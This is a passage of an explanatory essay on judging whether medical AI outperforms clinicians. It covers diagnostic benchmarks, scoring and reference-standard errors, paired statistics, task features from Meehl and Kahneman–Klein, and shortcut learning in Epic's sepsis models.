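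MAI-DxO comes closer to that situation because it has to decide what to ask. But its patient is the Gatekeeper, which always answers in clear clinical language. When a player orders a test that the original case never mentioned, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because saying that no result was available would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's answers for Nori and colleagues flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. The simulation therefore seems fair to both sides, but real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and leave things out. Microsoft and Beth Israel plan a study in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

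### What counts as correct

The scoring rule can change a result as much as the choice of cases. Brodeur and colleagues report three scores for the same set of o1-preview answers to 143 journal cases. The model's first suggestion was correct in 52% of cases, and its list included the correct diagnosis in 78%. When a very close or potentially helpful suggestion also counted, the model succeeded in 98%.

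Scores under different rules therefore can't be meaningfully compared. The rule behind the 67% at triage allowed five guesses and gave credit for a near miss, while the rule behind MAI-DxO's 83% allowed only one final diagnosis, after any number of questions and tests. A generous rule can also hide a real difference, because when both sides score close to 100%, neither can lead by much.

The scoring rule may favour a particular kind of system. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues found language models highly accurate at final diagnosis but worse at producing a differential, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Those models would look better in a contest scored only on the final diagnosis than in one that also scored the differential.

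In Boston, two other physicians applied the rule by grading each list from 0 to 5 and counting a 4 or 5 as a success. They gave the same grade to only 54% of the lists and settled the rest by discussion. Their disagreement probably did not favour either side, because the researchers had put all the lists into the same format and the graders could rarely tell whether a list came from a person or a model. When asked to guess, one grader chose "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

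Microsoft used a language model, o3, to grade each diagnosis from 1 to 5 against a rubric written by physicians, in which a 4 meant that treatment would stay largely the same. The 2025 version of MAI-DxO also ran on o3, so the grader might have favoured answers from its own model. Nori and colleagues had physicians regrade 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones. The physicians disagreed with the grader on five of the 112, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. A bias large enough to explain a lead of 47 points would have shown up in this check.

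### When the reference standard is wrong

So far we have assumed that the correct diagnosis is known, but the reference standard can contain errors, which affect models and experts differently. Suppose 10 of the reference diagnoses for 100 patients are wrong. A model that always gives the true diagnosis would disagree with the reference in those 10 cases and score 90%.

Suppose an expert is truly right for 92 patients and wrong for 8. All 8 errors fall among the 10 patients whose reference answer is wrong, and the expert makes the same mistake as the reference each time. The scores are as follows.

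| | Perfect model | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Matches among the 90 correct reference answers | 90 | 90 |
| Matches among the 10 wrong reference answers | 0 | 8 |
| Measured score | 90% | 98% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 92% |

The model is truly 8 points ahead and appears to be 8 points behind.

The reversal happens because the expert and the reference share their mistakes. If the errors are unrelated, the damage is milder. For a yes-or-no question, let *a* be a judge's true accuracy and *e* the share of reference answers that are wrong. The judge matches the reference when both are right or both are wrong, so

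measured score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

and

measured margin = true margin × (1 − 2*e*).

If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, and those errors are unrelated to the mistakes of the model or the experts, a true lead of 8 points shrinks to a measured 6.4. The better side still scores higher as long as fewer than half of the reference answers are wrong.

A forecaster should therefore ask where the reference answers came from. They are likely to share the experts' mistakes when they are the opinions of doctors who had the same training and read the same notes. They are less likely to do so when they come from a biopsy or from what happened to the patient later. The Boston study falls between the two. Two physicians set the final diagnosis after reading the whole record, including follow-up visits, so they knew much that nobody knew at triage. But they also graded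 the lists, so any mistake they made about a patient would have carried over into the grades.

An error rate of 10% is not extreme. Libnanews reports that when clinicians reviewed 71 of Microsoft's emergency cases, they corrected 13 of the reference diagnoses, or 18%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 29%. If 18% of the unreviewed answers were also wrong, a perfect diagnostician would score about 82% on them. MAI-DxO's 80% would then be close to the highest score possible from correct diagnoses, and better models would score barely higher on this test.

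Errors were even more common in an early version of MedSafe-Dx, a safety test for medical AI that uses synthetic patients. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* explains that the test had given every patient with the same condition the same severity. Clinicians noticed that many answers marked as failures looked reasonable. When the developers checked the old labels against a reference based on the medical literature, the two disagreed on 37 of 142 cases (26%).

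Corrections can introduce bias. If reviewers recheck only the cases where a model lost a point, its score can only go up, while the physicians' lost points go unexamined. It is fairer to recheck a random sample of cases and hide both sides' answers from the reviewers.

### Which errors cost most

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. In an emergency department, missing a heart attack is much worse than confusing two mild infections, and a model can be more accurate than the doctors while making more of the dangerous mistakes.

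Suppose a model misdiagnoses 20 of 100 patients, with 6 dangerous misses among them, and physicians misdiagnose 30, with 4 dangerous misses. Let an ordinary error cost 1 and a dangerous one cost *k*. The totals are

model: 14 + 6*k*

physicians: 26 + 4*k*

The model has the lower total as long as *k* is below 6. If a dangerous miss is 10 times as bad as an ordinary error, the model's total is 74 and the physicians' is 66, so the physicians did better even though they were right less often.

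One of the o1-preview experiments measured dangerous misses directly, which made it the measure closest to patient safety. The researchers used 20 virtual patients from a training course and, for 18 of them, had a list of diagnoses that a doctor must not overlook. The model included a median of 92% of the listed diagnoses, which was not significantly better than senior physicians, doctors in training or the older GPT-4. Its lead was much clearer when the written reasoning for the same patients was graded, with perfect grades for 78 of 80 write-ups by o1-preview and 28 of 80 by senior physicians. Eighteen patients are too few to show that there was no difference in dangerous misses, so a forecaster who cares mainly about those can learn little from this experiment about whether the model or the doctors would do better.

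Unnecessary tests waste money and can harm patients. Nori and colleagues estimated a price for every test and visit, so that neither the physicians nor MAI-DxO could order everything for free. The physicians spent an average of $2,963 per case. One setting of MAI-DxO reached 79.9% accuracy for about $2,400, and another reached 85.5% for $7,184. The cheaper setting was more accurate than the physicians and spent less, so heavy testing is unlikely to explain its advantage. However, the prices leave out pain, delay and the risks of a biopsy. The study also included no healthy patients, so it could not count how many people would be sent for a biopsy because of a false alarm.

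### How much could be chance

Even a well-designed contest gives a different result on a different set of patients. For a score of 67% on 76 patients, the standard error is

√(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.054

or 5.4 points. Going two standard errors either way gives a range of about 56% to 78%. The same calculation gives roughly 44% to 67% for the first physician, whose score was 55%.

The model's lead may be meaningful even though the two ranges overlap. The ranges treat the scores as if they came from separate groups of patients, but the model and the experts diagnosed the same 76. A paired analysis accounts for this by comparing them on the patients whom only one side diagnosed correctly. Patients whom both got right, or both got wrong, give no information about who is better.

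The scores alone do not reveal how many such patients there were. The model got 51 right and the first physician 42, a difference of 9, which could arise in different ways:

| Only o1 right | Only the physician right | Both right | Neither right | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the two were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 41 | 24 | about 1% |
| 24 | 15 | 27 | 10 | about 20% |

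Both rows are invented, and both fit the published scores. In the first, the model is almost certainly better on patients like these, but in the second, the same 9-patient lead could easily be luck. Readers cannot work out how strong the evidence is from the two percentages alone, so anyone who publishes a comparison should also report how many cases only the model got right and how many only the expert got right.

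Brodeur and colleagues analysed the emergency results with a statistical model that can allow for repeated answers about the same patient. They found significant differences at triage and after the emergency physician's evaluation, but not at admission. They also published paired counts for a comparison of o1-preview and GPT-4 on 70 journal cases. The models did equally well on 48, o1-preview did better on 17 and GPT-4 did better on 5. If the models were equally good, the 22 cases where they differed would split at least this unevenly less than 2% of the time.

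Pairing accounts for chance differences in which patients arrived, but not in which physicians took part. The Boston test had only two physicians. Two others might have scored several points higher or lower, and adding patients would not fix that. A hospital that wants to compare a model with its own staff needs enough patients, a number it can calculate in advance, and enough of its physicians to represent the rest.

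## Judging from the task whether a model is likely to win

A forecaster often has to estimate the probability that a model will outperform experts before anyone has run a fair comparison, which takes time, patients and clinicians. The forecaster may know only what the inputs are, how the experts learned the task, and which past outcomes a hospital has on file. Researchers have proposed several features of a task that should favour the model or the expert. A feature can make a task easier or harder for both without changing which does better, so it helps to start with how well either could possibly do.

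### The predictability ceiling

The inputs limit how accurate any prediction can be. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and knows only one test result for each, which splits them into two groups of 500. In the first group 200 will develop a complication, and in the second 100 will. The best anyone can do is rank the first group above the second. If we randomly pick one patient who will have the complication and one who won't, this ranking puts them in the right order 38% of the time, in the wrong order 14% of the time, and ties them otherwise. Counting a tie as half, the AUROC is 0.62. Neither a larger neural network nor a more experienced clinician can raise that figure using only this test.

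The ceiling also limits how far a model can outperform clinicians. If clinicians who see only this test's result score 0.58, the best possible model would lead them by 4 points. Clinicians who also examine the patients have more information, so their ceiling is higher.

In a real task nobody knows the ceiling on accuracy, but if many capable teams try and all reach about the same accuracy, the ceiling is probably not much higher. Salganik and colleagues (2020) organised such an attempt, the Fragile Families Challenge, and reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families from the birth of a child. Teams received nearly 13,000 variables collected up to the age of nine, plus six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict those outcomes for the rest. The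 outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and eviction, and the main caregiver's job loss and participation in job training.

A total of 160 teams submitted valid predictions. The organisers scored them by *R*², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. An *R*² of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11% smaller than if every family got the same prediction, and at 0.05 it is less than 3% smaller. A regression with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

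The limit on accuracy may be higher than these results suggest, because 4,000 families are few for learning from 13,000 variables. The challenge also gives no direct evidence about whether models would beat human experts, because no experts competed. It does give forecasters a reason not to expect much from a complicated model when a simple one does badly on the same data.

A model can outperform experts even when the best achievable accuracy is low. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) compares the views on when to trust experts of Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had spent much of his studying experts who judge well. They agreed that formulas outperform people when the cues are weak, because statistical analysis is better at finding weak cues and a formula applies them the same way every time.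 Their example is personal loans, where few borrowers default, the signs are faint, and formulas have largely replaced loan officers. But they add that a formula's accuracy remains limited in such conditions. A model may therefore beat the experts and still be too inaccurate to use.

### Reading a finding and predicting an event

A photograph of the eye can show damage that is already there. Whether a patient will die within a year depends partly on falls, infections and treatment decisions that haven't happened yet, so the highest achievable accuracy is usually lower. This fits the modest scores of both models and clinicians in Colunga-Lozano and colleagues' review of prognosis.

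When a task allows high accuracy, both models and human experts can do well, so high achievable accuracy alone does not predict a large gap between them. For example, models and human graders were almost equally accurate at detecting macular degeneration.

The contrast between present and future also has exceptions. Sepsis Watch warns of a condition that may still be developing, yet it scored above 0.9 in Ohio, probably because the body's reaction often changes the measurements before the diagnosis is clear. Even a tumour that is already present may not show on an X-ray if it is small. A more useful question is whether the condition has already affected the data the model will receive.

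### Regular patterns and prompt feedback

Kahneman and Klein describe skilled intuition as recognition. An expert sees a cue that brings back what happened in similar cases. This requires cues that actually predict the outcomes, and enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit have both. Kahneman and Klein cite research in which such nurses detected life-threatening infections in babies before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but when interviewers took them through particular cases, they identified a range of signs. Some of these were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

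Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise of this kind appears only under identifiable conditions. These conditions apply to particular tasks more than to whole professions. James Shanteau, in a review that Kahneman and Klein discuss, listed livestock judges and test pilots as having real expertise and stockbrokers and psychiatrists as lacking it, but he put physicians and nurses on both lists.

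A model can beat experts even where these conditions hold. Chess has regular patterns and prompt feedback, and it produces superb experts, but computers have long been better than all of them. Regularity helps a model learn too, and recorded feedback can serve as its training data. Kahneman and Klein also expect algorithms to win where outcomes are almost perfectly predictable, because people's attention lapses. By their account, experts therefore have the best chance where the cues are reliable enough for people to learn but not so reliable that people err only through lapses of attention.

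Feedback can also fail to help. In a 1965 study by Lewis Goldberg, which Grove and Meehl describe, judges classified psychiatric patients from a personality test and learned after each of 861 cases whether they had been right. They still did much worse than an equation that gave four of the test's scales equal weight. Feedback can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often suspected that patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

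### Many cues, weighed consistently

Goldberg also found a way to measure how much accuracy people lose by being inconsistent. In a study published in 1970, he had 29 clinicians judge from 11 scales of a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that predicted the clinician's own judgments and weighted the scales the same way for every patient. He then checked the equations against the real diagnoses, which he had not used to fit them, and they were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modeled on.

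The arithmetic is simple if we measure accuracy by correlation with the outcome. Let *m* be the accuracy of a judge's own rule, *c* the correlation between the rule and what the judge actually says, and *d* the correlation between the judge's departures from the rule and the outcome. Then

**judge's accuracy = *c* × *m* + √(1 − *c*²) × *d***

Suppose *m* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8. If the departures are pure noise, *d* is 0 and the judge's accuracy is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the rule. But if the departures reflect something real about the patient, *d* is positive, and the judge matches the rule's accuracy when *d* is about 0.17.

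The exact weights often matter less than using them consistently. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found in 1974 that even randomly chosen weights did as well as the equations that imitated judges, provided each cue counted in the right direction. So on a task with a dozen weak cues, even a crude formula is likely to beat people who combine the cues in their heads.

Goldberg's effect is small, though Grove and Meehl report that it appeared in 15 studies on a variety of tasks. It is not enough to predict whether a model will outperform doctors. Prognostic scores also combine many cues consistently, but they did not outperform doctors overall in Colunga-Lozano and colleagues' review. This may be because doctors who have examined their patients have better reasons to depart from a rule than Goldberg's clinicians had.

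### Information only the expert has

Meehl's broken leg is the standard example of a good reason to depart from a formula. Grove and Meehl explain why such cases rarely determine whether the clinician or the formula is more accurate. On a yes-or-no question, the two scores can differ only because of the cases on which the clinician and the formula disagree. A clinician who disagrees with the formula in 20 of 100 cases must be right in at least 11 of those 20 to score higher. Suppose 5 of the 20 are real broken-leg cases, and the clinician gets all of them right. The other 15 disagreements come from the clinician's ordinary inconsistency, and the clinician gets 5 of those right. The clinician is then right in 10 of the 20 cases, which ties the formula.

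Clinicians seldom predicted better than formulas in the studies, so Grove and Meehl infer that clinicians were usually wrong when they departed from a formula's prediction. They concede that some departures may have been right, but they knew of no study that had separated these from the mistaken ones.

The broken-leg example is persuasive because anyone can verify the fact and its consequence is practically certain. A forecaster can apply the same two tests to anything the expert will know and the model won't. A patient's visible struggle to breathe nearly passes both, while an impression that someone lacks motivation usually fails both. It also matters whether the model could be given the information. Grove and Meehl point out that a formula can use a nurse's note or a clinician's rating as an input. The language model in the Boston emergency study used doctors' notes in much the same way.

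### The amount and quality of recorded outcomes

A model trained for a specific task needs past cases with known answers. Kahneman and Klein say a formula is worth building only if there is a body of similar cases, people can measure the outcome reliably, and there is confidence that the list of inputs is adequate. A rare disease may not provide enough cases, and a vague outcome such as "good recovery" may be hard to measure reliably.

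*Why Skin Lesions are Peanuts and Brain Tumors Harder Nuts*, an informal analysis in The Gradient, applies this idea to medical images. A photograph of a skin lesion is already centred on the lesion. A mammogram consists of four large images in which a cancer may take up a tiny area, so a model trained only on which patients had cancer must first learn to locate the relevant area. Three-dimensional scans are harder still.

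The analysis separates "data-limited" tasks, where the correct answers come from a better test such as a biopsy, from "label-limited" tasks, where they come from doctors reading the same images. With enough data, a model should beat the doctors on a data-limited task. It can't beat them by much on a label-limited task, because the doctors' opinions define what is correct.

The studies that The Gradient lists roughly fit this pattern. In four of them, biopsies supplied most or all of the answers. The model outperformed all or most of the human readers in three of those four, which covered breast cancer on mammograms, lung cancer on CT scans and lung nodules on X-rays. In the fourth, on skin tumours, it was about level with 16 dermatologists. A model for diabetic eye disease, whose answers came from eye specialists, was also about level with human experts. But in a contest to find breast cancer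 that had spread to lymph nodes, the best five algorithms beat 11 pathologists working under time pressure, even though they had only 270 slides to learn from and the answers came from pathologists. Without time pressure, the two sides were about equal. All of the listed papers claimed human-level performance, so the list can't be used to estimate how often a model fails despite having plenty of biopsies.

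### Outcomes missing because of past decisions

A hospital may have a huge number of records and still lack outcomes that a model needs, because only the patients doctors chose to test have results. Imagine 1,000 emergency patients whose records look identical. Doctors test the 200 who look most unwell and find a blocked heart artery in 40 of them, or 20%. Of the 800 they send home, 16 also have a blockage, or 2%, but nobody finds out. The true rate is 56 in 1,000, or 5.6%. A model trained only on the tested patients would estimate the risk at 20% for all 1,000. If its developers instead counted every untested patient as healthy, it would estimate 4%.

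Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) faced this problem in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a study of how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained a model to predict which tests would find something. For untested patients, they looked at deaths and heart attacks after the visit, which enter the records whether or not anyone ordered a test. Doctors had tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and those patients gained little from testing. Doctors had also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had heart attacks or died.

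The doctors might have had good reasons not to test that were not in the record, such as a patient being too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore compared shifts when doctors tested more patients with shifts when they tested fewer, since patients could not choose which shift they arrived on. The comparison supported the conclusion that doctors were testing too few high-risk patients. The doctors seemed to think about risk too simply and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain, as one would expect when people combine many cues in their heads.

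A model may still outperform experts when outcomes are missing for some patients, but a high score on tested patients is weak evidence of how it will do on untested ones. A forecaster should ask who decided which outcomes the hospital recorded, and whether another outcome, such as death or a later admission, is available for every patient.

### Stability over time

A model is trained on past cases, so Kahneman and Klein also require that changing conditions be unlikely to make it obsolete. A clinician can take a new treatment into account the day they hear about it, but a task-trained model may need many new cases first.

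Grove and Meehl reply that changes also make clinicians less accurate, since their judgment comes from past experience too. They add that formulas with equal weights still predict well after such changes. Suppose an outcome depends on two unrelated cues whose best weights are 3 and 1, then change to 1 and 3. A model that keeps the old weights achieves only 60% of the correlation that the new best weights would achieve. A formula that weights the cues equally achieves 89% of the best possible correlation both before and after the change. However, equal weights offer little protection if one cue's relationship with the outcome reverses.

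Grove and Meehl knew of no general finding about how fast formulas go out of date. The instability of a task is therefore a better reason to use a simple model, or to retrain often, than to expect the experts to win. Instability favours the experts most when the change is sudden and somebody tells them about it.

### Answers that are cheap to check

Much of the recent discussion of general-purpose models concerns whether a task's answers can be checked quickly and cheaply. If they can, developers can train a model on the task by rewarding the attempts that pass. The check also helps when the model is in use, because the model can try again after a failure. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Without a check, nobody knows which of the five to use, so the chance of choosing a correct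 one stays at 30%.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They note that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use the first kind, where progress has been rapid. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an attempt to test open-ended work. The researchers took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The papers' original authors reviewed the two resulting papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed promising directions but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data, and they responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers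 knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach.

Figures from inside an AI company fit the theory less well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, without help, its agents completed 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. If ease of checking were all that mattered, agents should have done better at code than at communication, because programmers can test code at least partly automatically, while no automatic test can establish that a message is clear and persuasive. Other differences, such as how much of an existing system an agent must understand,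 probably matter too.

The success rates also depend on which tasks people hand over. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what its researchers delegate. Without a human score for comparison, a success rate also doesn't show how far the model is ahead of or behind people. A hospital can check a drug dose against a reference table in seconds, but may wait years to learn whether a diabetes treatment plan was right.

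### How far these features have been tested

Nearly all of this evidence consists of explanations researchers gave after they knew the results. Shanteau sorted professions whose records were already known, and The Gradient's analysis began with successful models. Grove and colleagues did search their collection for features associated with the model winning, but found almost none.

It would also be circular to call a task unpredictable because experts failed at it, then use its unpredictability to forecast that experts will fail. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that it can be hard to tell how predictable an environment is. When Philip Tetlock began his study of political forecasts, nobody knew how it would turn out. Fifteen years later it was clear that the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of people who merely read newspapers.

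A forecaster can avoid this circularity by measuring the feature separately. For instance, fitting a simple regression to a hospital's past cases gives a rough lower estimate of the ceiling before any expert has made a prediction. To properly test the features, someone would have to rate a set of new tasks, write down the probability that the model will win each one, and only then run the comparisons. None of the researchers discussed here did that. Researchers working on general-purpose models have come closer by developing numerical profiles of tasks.

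### Two clinical tasks compared

Suppose a hospital is considering two new task-trained models. One would look for breast cancer on screening mammograms, competing with radiologists. The other would use monitor readings and laboratory results to warn of infection in newborns in intensive care, competing with bedside nurses.

| Feature | Cancer on mammograms | Infection in newborns |
|---|---|---|
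| Trace in the model's inputs | Often visible in the image | Partly in the record, partly only at the bedside |
| Experts' feedback | Prompt for women they recall, slow for cancers they miss | Usually within days |
| Information only the expert has | Little, if the model also gets earlier scans | Signs that nurses see and may not write down |
| Recorded outcomes | Many biopsies, but only for suspicious scans | Fewer cases, with tests mainly when someone is worried |
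| Stability | New scanners can change the images | New monitors and treatments can change the readings |
| Checking an answer | Further imaging and a biopsy | A blood test, which can miss early infection |

The features suggest that the model is more likely to win on mammograms and the nurses on newborns. Models have already beaten radiologists at reading mammograms, so a correct prediction there would not show that the features are useful.

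Because nobody has properly tested the features, they should move a forecast only modestly. The comparison classes from earlier give a starting probability of 67% for a model that reads images and 48% for a risk score competing with clinicians who have seen the patient. Changing the odds by a factor of 1.5 raises the first probability to 75% and lowers the second to 38%. The factor is a judgment, and the main reason for lowering the second figure is that the nurses have information the model lacks. If the hospital had the nurses record what they notice and gave those observations to the model, that reason would largely disappear, and the forecast should return to about 48%.

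## Checking what information a model relies on

Giving a model the nurses' observations should make it more accurate, but its predictions may then only reflect what the nurses already suspect. Suppose a nurse notices that a baby looks unwell and a doctor orders a blood test. A model that raises its risk score because of the order will often be right, but the staff learn nothing from it. The order is a shortcut, a clue that predicts the answer in the development data but is absent or misleading where the model is needed. A warning would help most before anyone is worried, when no test has been ordered.

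A model can score well using only such a clue. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors order a lactate test, which can reveal that tissues are short of oxygen, for 40 of those 50 and for 95 of the other 950. A model that flags exactly the patients with an order has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUROC of 0.85. Before the doctors place their orders, it gives all 1,000 patients the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

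### Shortcuts and data leakage

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reliance on doctors' orders from data leakage. Leakage means training or testing a model on information that would not have been available at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code or a later note. A lactate order from 10:00 is a legitimate input to a prediction at 10:15, so a check for leakage would not catch the model's reliance on it. Whereas leakage makes a score meaningless for any real use, a model that relies on orders may still be useful for ranking patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. However, its score doesn't show how well it would do before doctors suspect sepsis.

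Clinicians' actions can carry a lot of information. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models used only administrative data and records of what the care team did. Without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, these models were nearly as accurate as published models that used the full record.

Medical models have a long history of relying on shortcuts. In the 1990s, researchers found that a model for predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which improved their survival, so using the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Later, models for detecting a collapsed lung on X-rays did better when the image showed a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. Some models for detecting pneumonia had partly learned to recognise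 which hospital took the X-ray, because some hospitals had far more cases.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, built its first sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

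In 2021, Wong and colleagues found that the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan. At the cut-off they examined, the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

A later study at the same medical center, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the model was relying on doctors' suspicions. It used 77,582 hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, a period that overlaps with the earlier study. The researchers scored the model three times, each time counting fewer of its predictions. The strictest scoring counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood).

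| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first relevant order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the hospitalizations. Before the first order, a flagged patient was therefore about as likely to develop sepsis as a patient picked at random.

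In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, staff had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. When Kamran and colleagues used the blood culture as the cutoff, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, whereas using fluids reduced it only to 0.61. Doctors often order a culture when they strongly suspect infection, so the larger drop is consistent with the model picking up their suspicion. Antibiotics were also one of the model's inputs.

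Part of the drop occurred because the model had less information earlier in the stay. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell 9 points, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell 15. This suggests that roughly 9 of the 15 points came from having less data and 6 from the orders. The split is uncertain because two models may lose different amounts when they have less data.

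The scoring method probably also affected the results. Kamran and colleagues gave each patient the highest score from the period they counted, since a hospital's alert goes off the first time a score reaches the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours. At one score every 20 minutes, those periods contain about 15 and 258 scores. If every score were an independent random number, the patient without sepsis would have the higher maximum about 94% of the time, and the AUROC would be about 0.05. A real patient's scores resemble one another, so the effect is much smaller, but it can push a useless model's AUROC below 0.5. Differences in length of stay probably also inflated the 0.87, because patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours in total, compared with 86 for patients without it.

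### Whether different definitions explain the gap

The Michigan researchers disagreed with Epic about the timing of sepsis as well as the use of billing codes. According to the University of Michigan, Epic had set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that such a model learns to predict which cases clinicians will recognise and when, even though clinicians sometimes miss sepsis.

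The definition of sepsis can considerably change a model's score. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested Epic's updated model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. For the same patients and predictions, the AUROC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (the definition most common in research), and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance.

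That is a spread of 9 points. The first model's score in Michigan was 13 to 20 points below Epic's range, so the choice of definition could explain a good part of the gap but probably not all of it. Dutta and colleagues also cite an outside study that used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the first model, at the top of Epic's range.

Timing can matter even more. Kamran and colleagues used the same patients and the same definition of sepsis, but the AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before a patient met the sepsis criteria. Epic's reported range lies between those two figures, so including some predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness could have produced a score like Epic's even at Michigan.

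A formal definition can also set the onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read accounts of eight real cases. It found that they would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that gives four hours' warning of Sepsis-3 may therefore still alert doctors later than they would have started treatment, although people reading a case account for a survey may suspect sepsis sooner than those on a busy ward.

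### Other hospitals and Epic's reply

The first model was less accurate at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises the study that found this, which covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. Valan and colleagues report the opposite for sepsis rates, but the university's summary quotes the study itself, which recommends such models mainly for hospitals with less severely ill patients.

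A 2026 meta-analysis by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65. None of the five tools averaged more than 0.79, and three, including the sepsis model, averaged below the uncertainty range of Epic's own figures.

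Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models. It said that hospitals can adapt its current sepsis model to their own data, and that researchers had independently validated that model at four health systems. This is a fair objection to using the 0.65 to predict the updated model's performance. But more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, and the old results remain relevant to them.

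### The updated model

Epic released the second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at the four health systems Epic mentioned. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, it still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

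The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, so it had not failed everywhere. The new version did better at every site, but all four systems had adjusted it to their own data, so the study can't show which change was responsible. The pattern across hospitals resembled the one in the nine-hospital study, with lower AUROCs where sepsis was more common. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 and 0.85 at two academic centers where sepsis occurred in 5.9% and 7.1% of encounters, and 0.90 and 0.92 at the two systems where it occurred in 3.7% and 2.2%.

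Dutta and colleagues also tried stopping at the first order, with less clear results. Under Sepsis-3, stopping at blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference, but this cutoff could remove very little because they had set the onset of Sepsis-3 at the earliest culture or antibiotic. Stopping at the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. They nevertheless concluded that the model's performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis.

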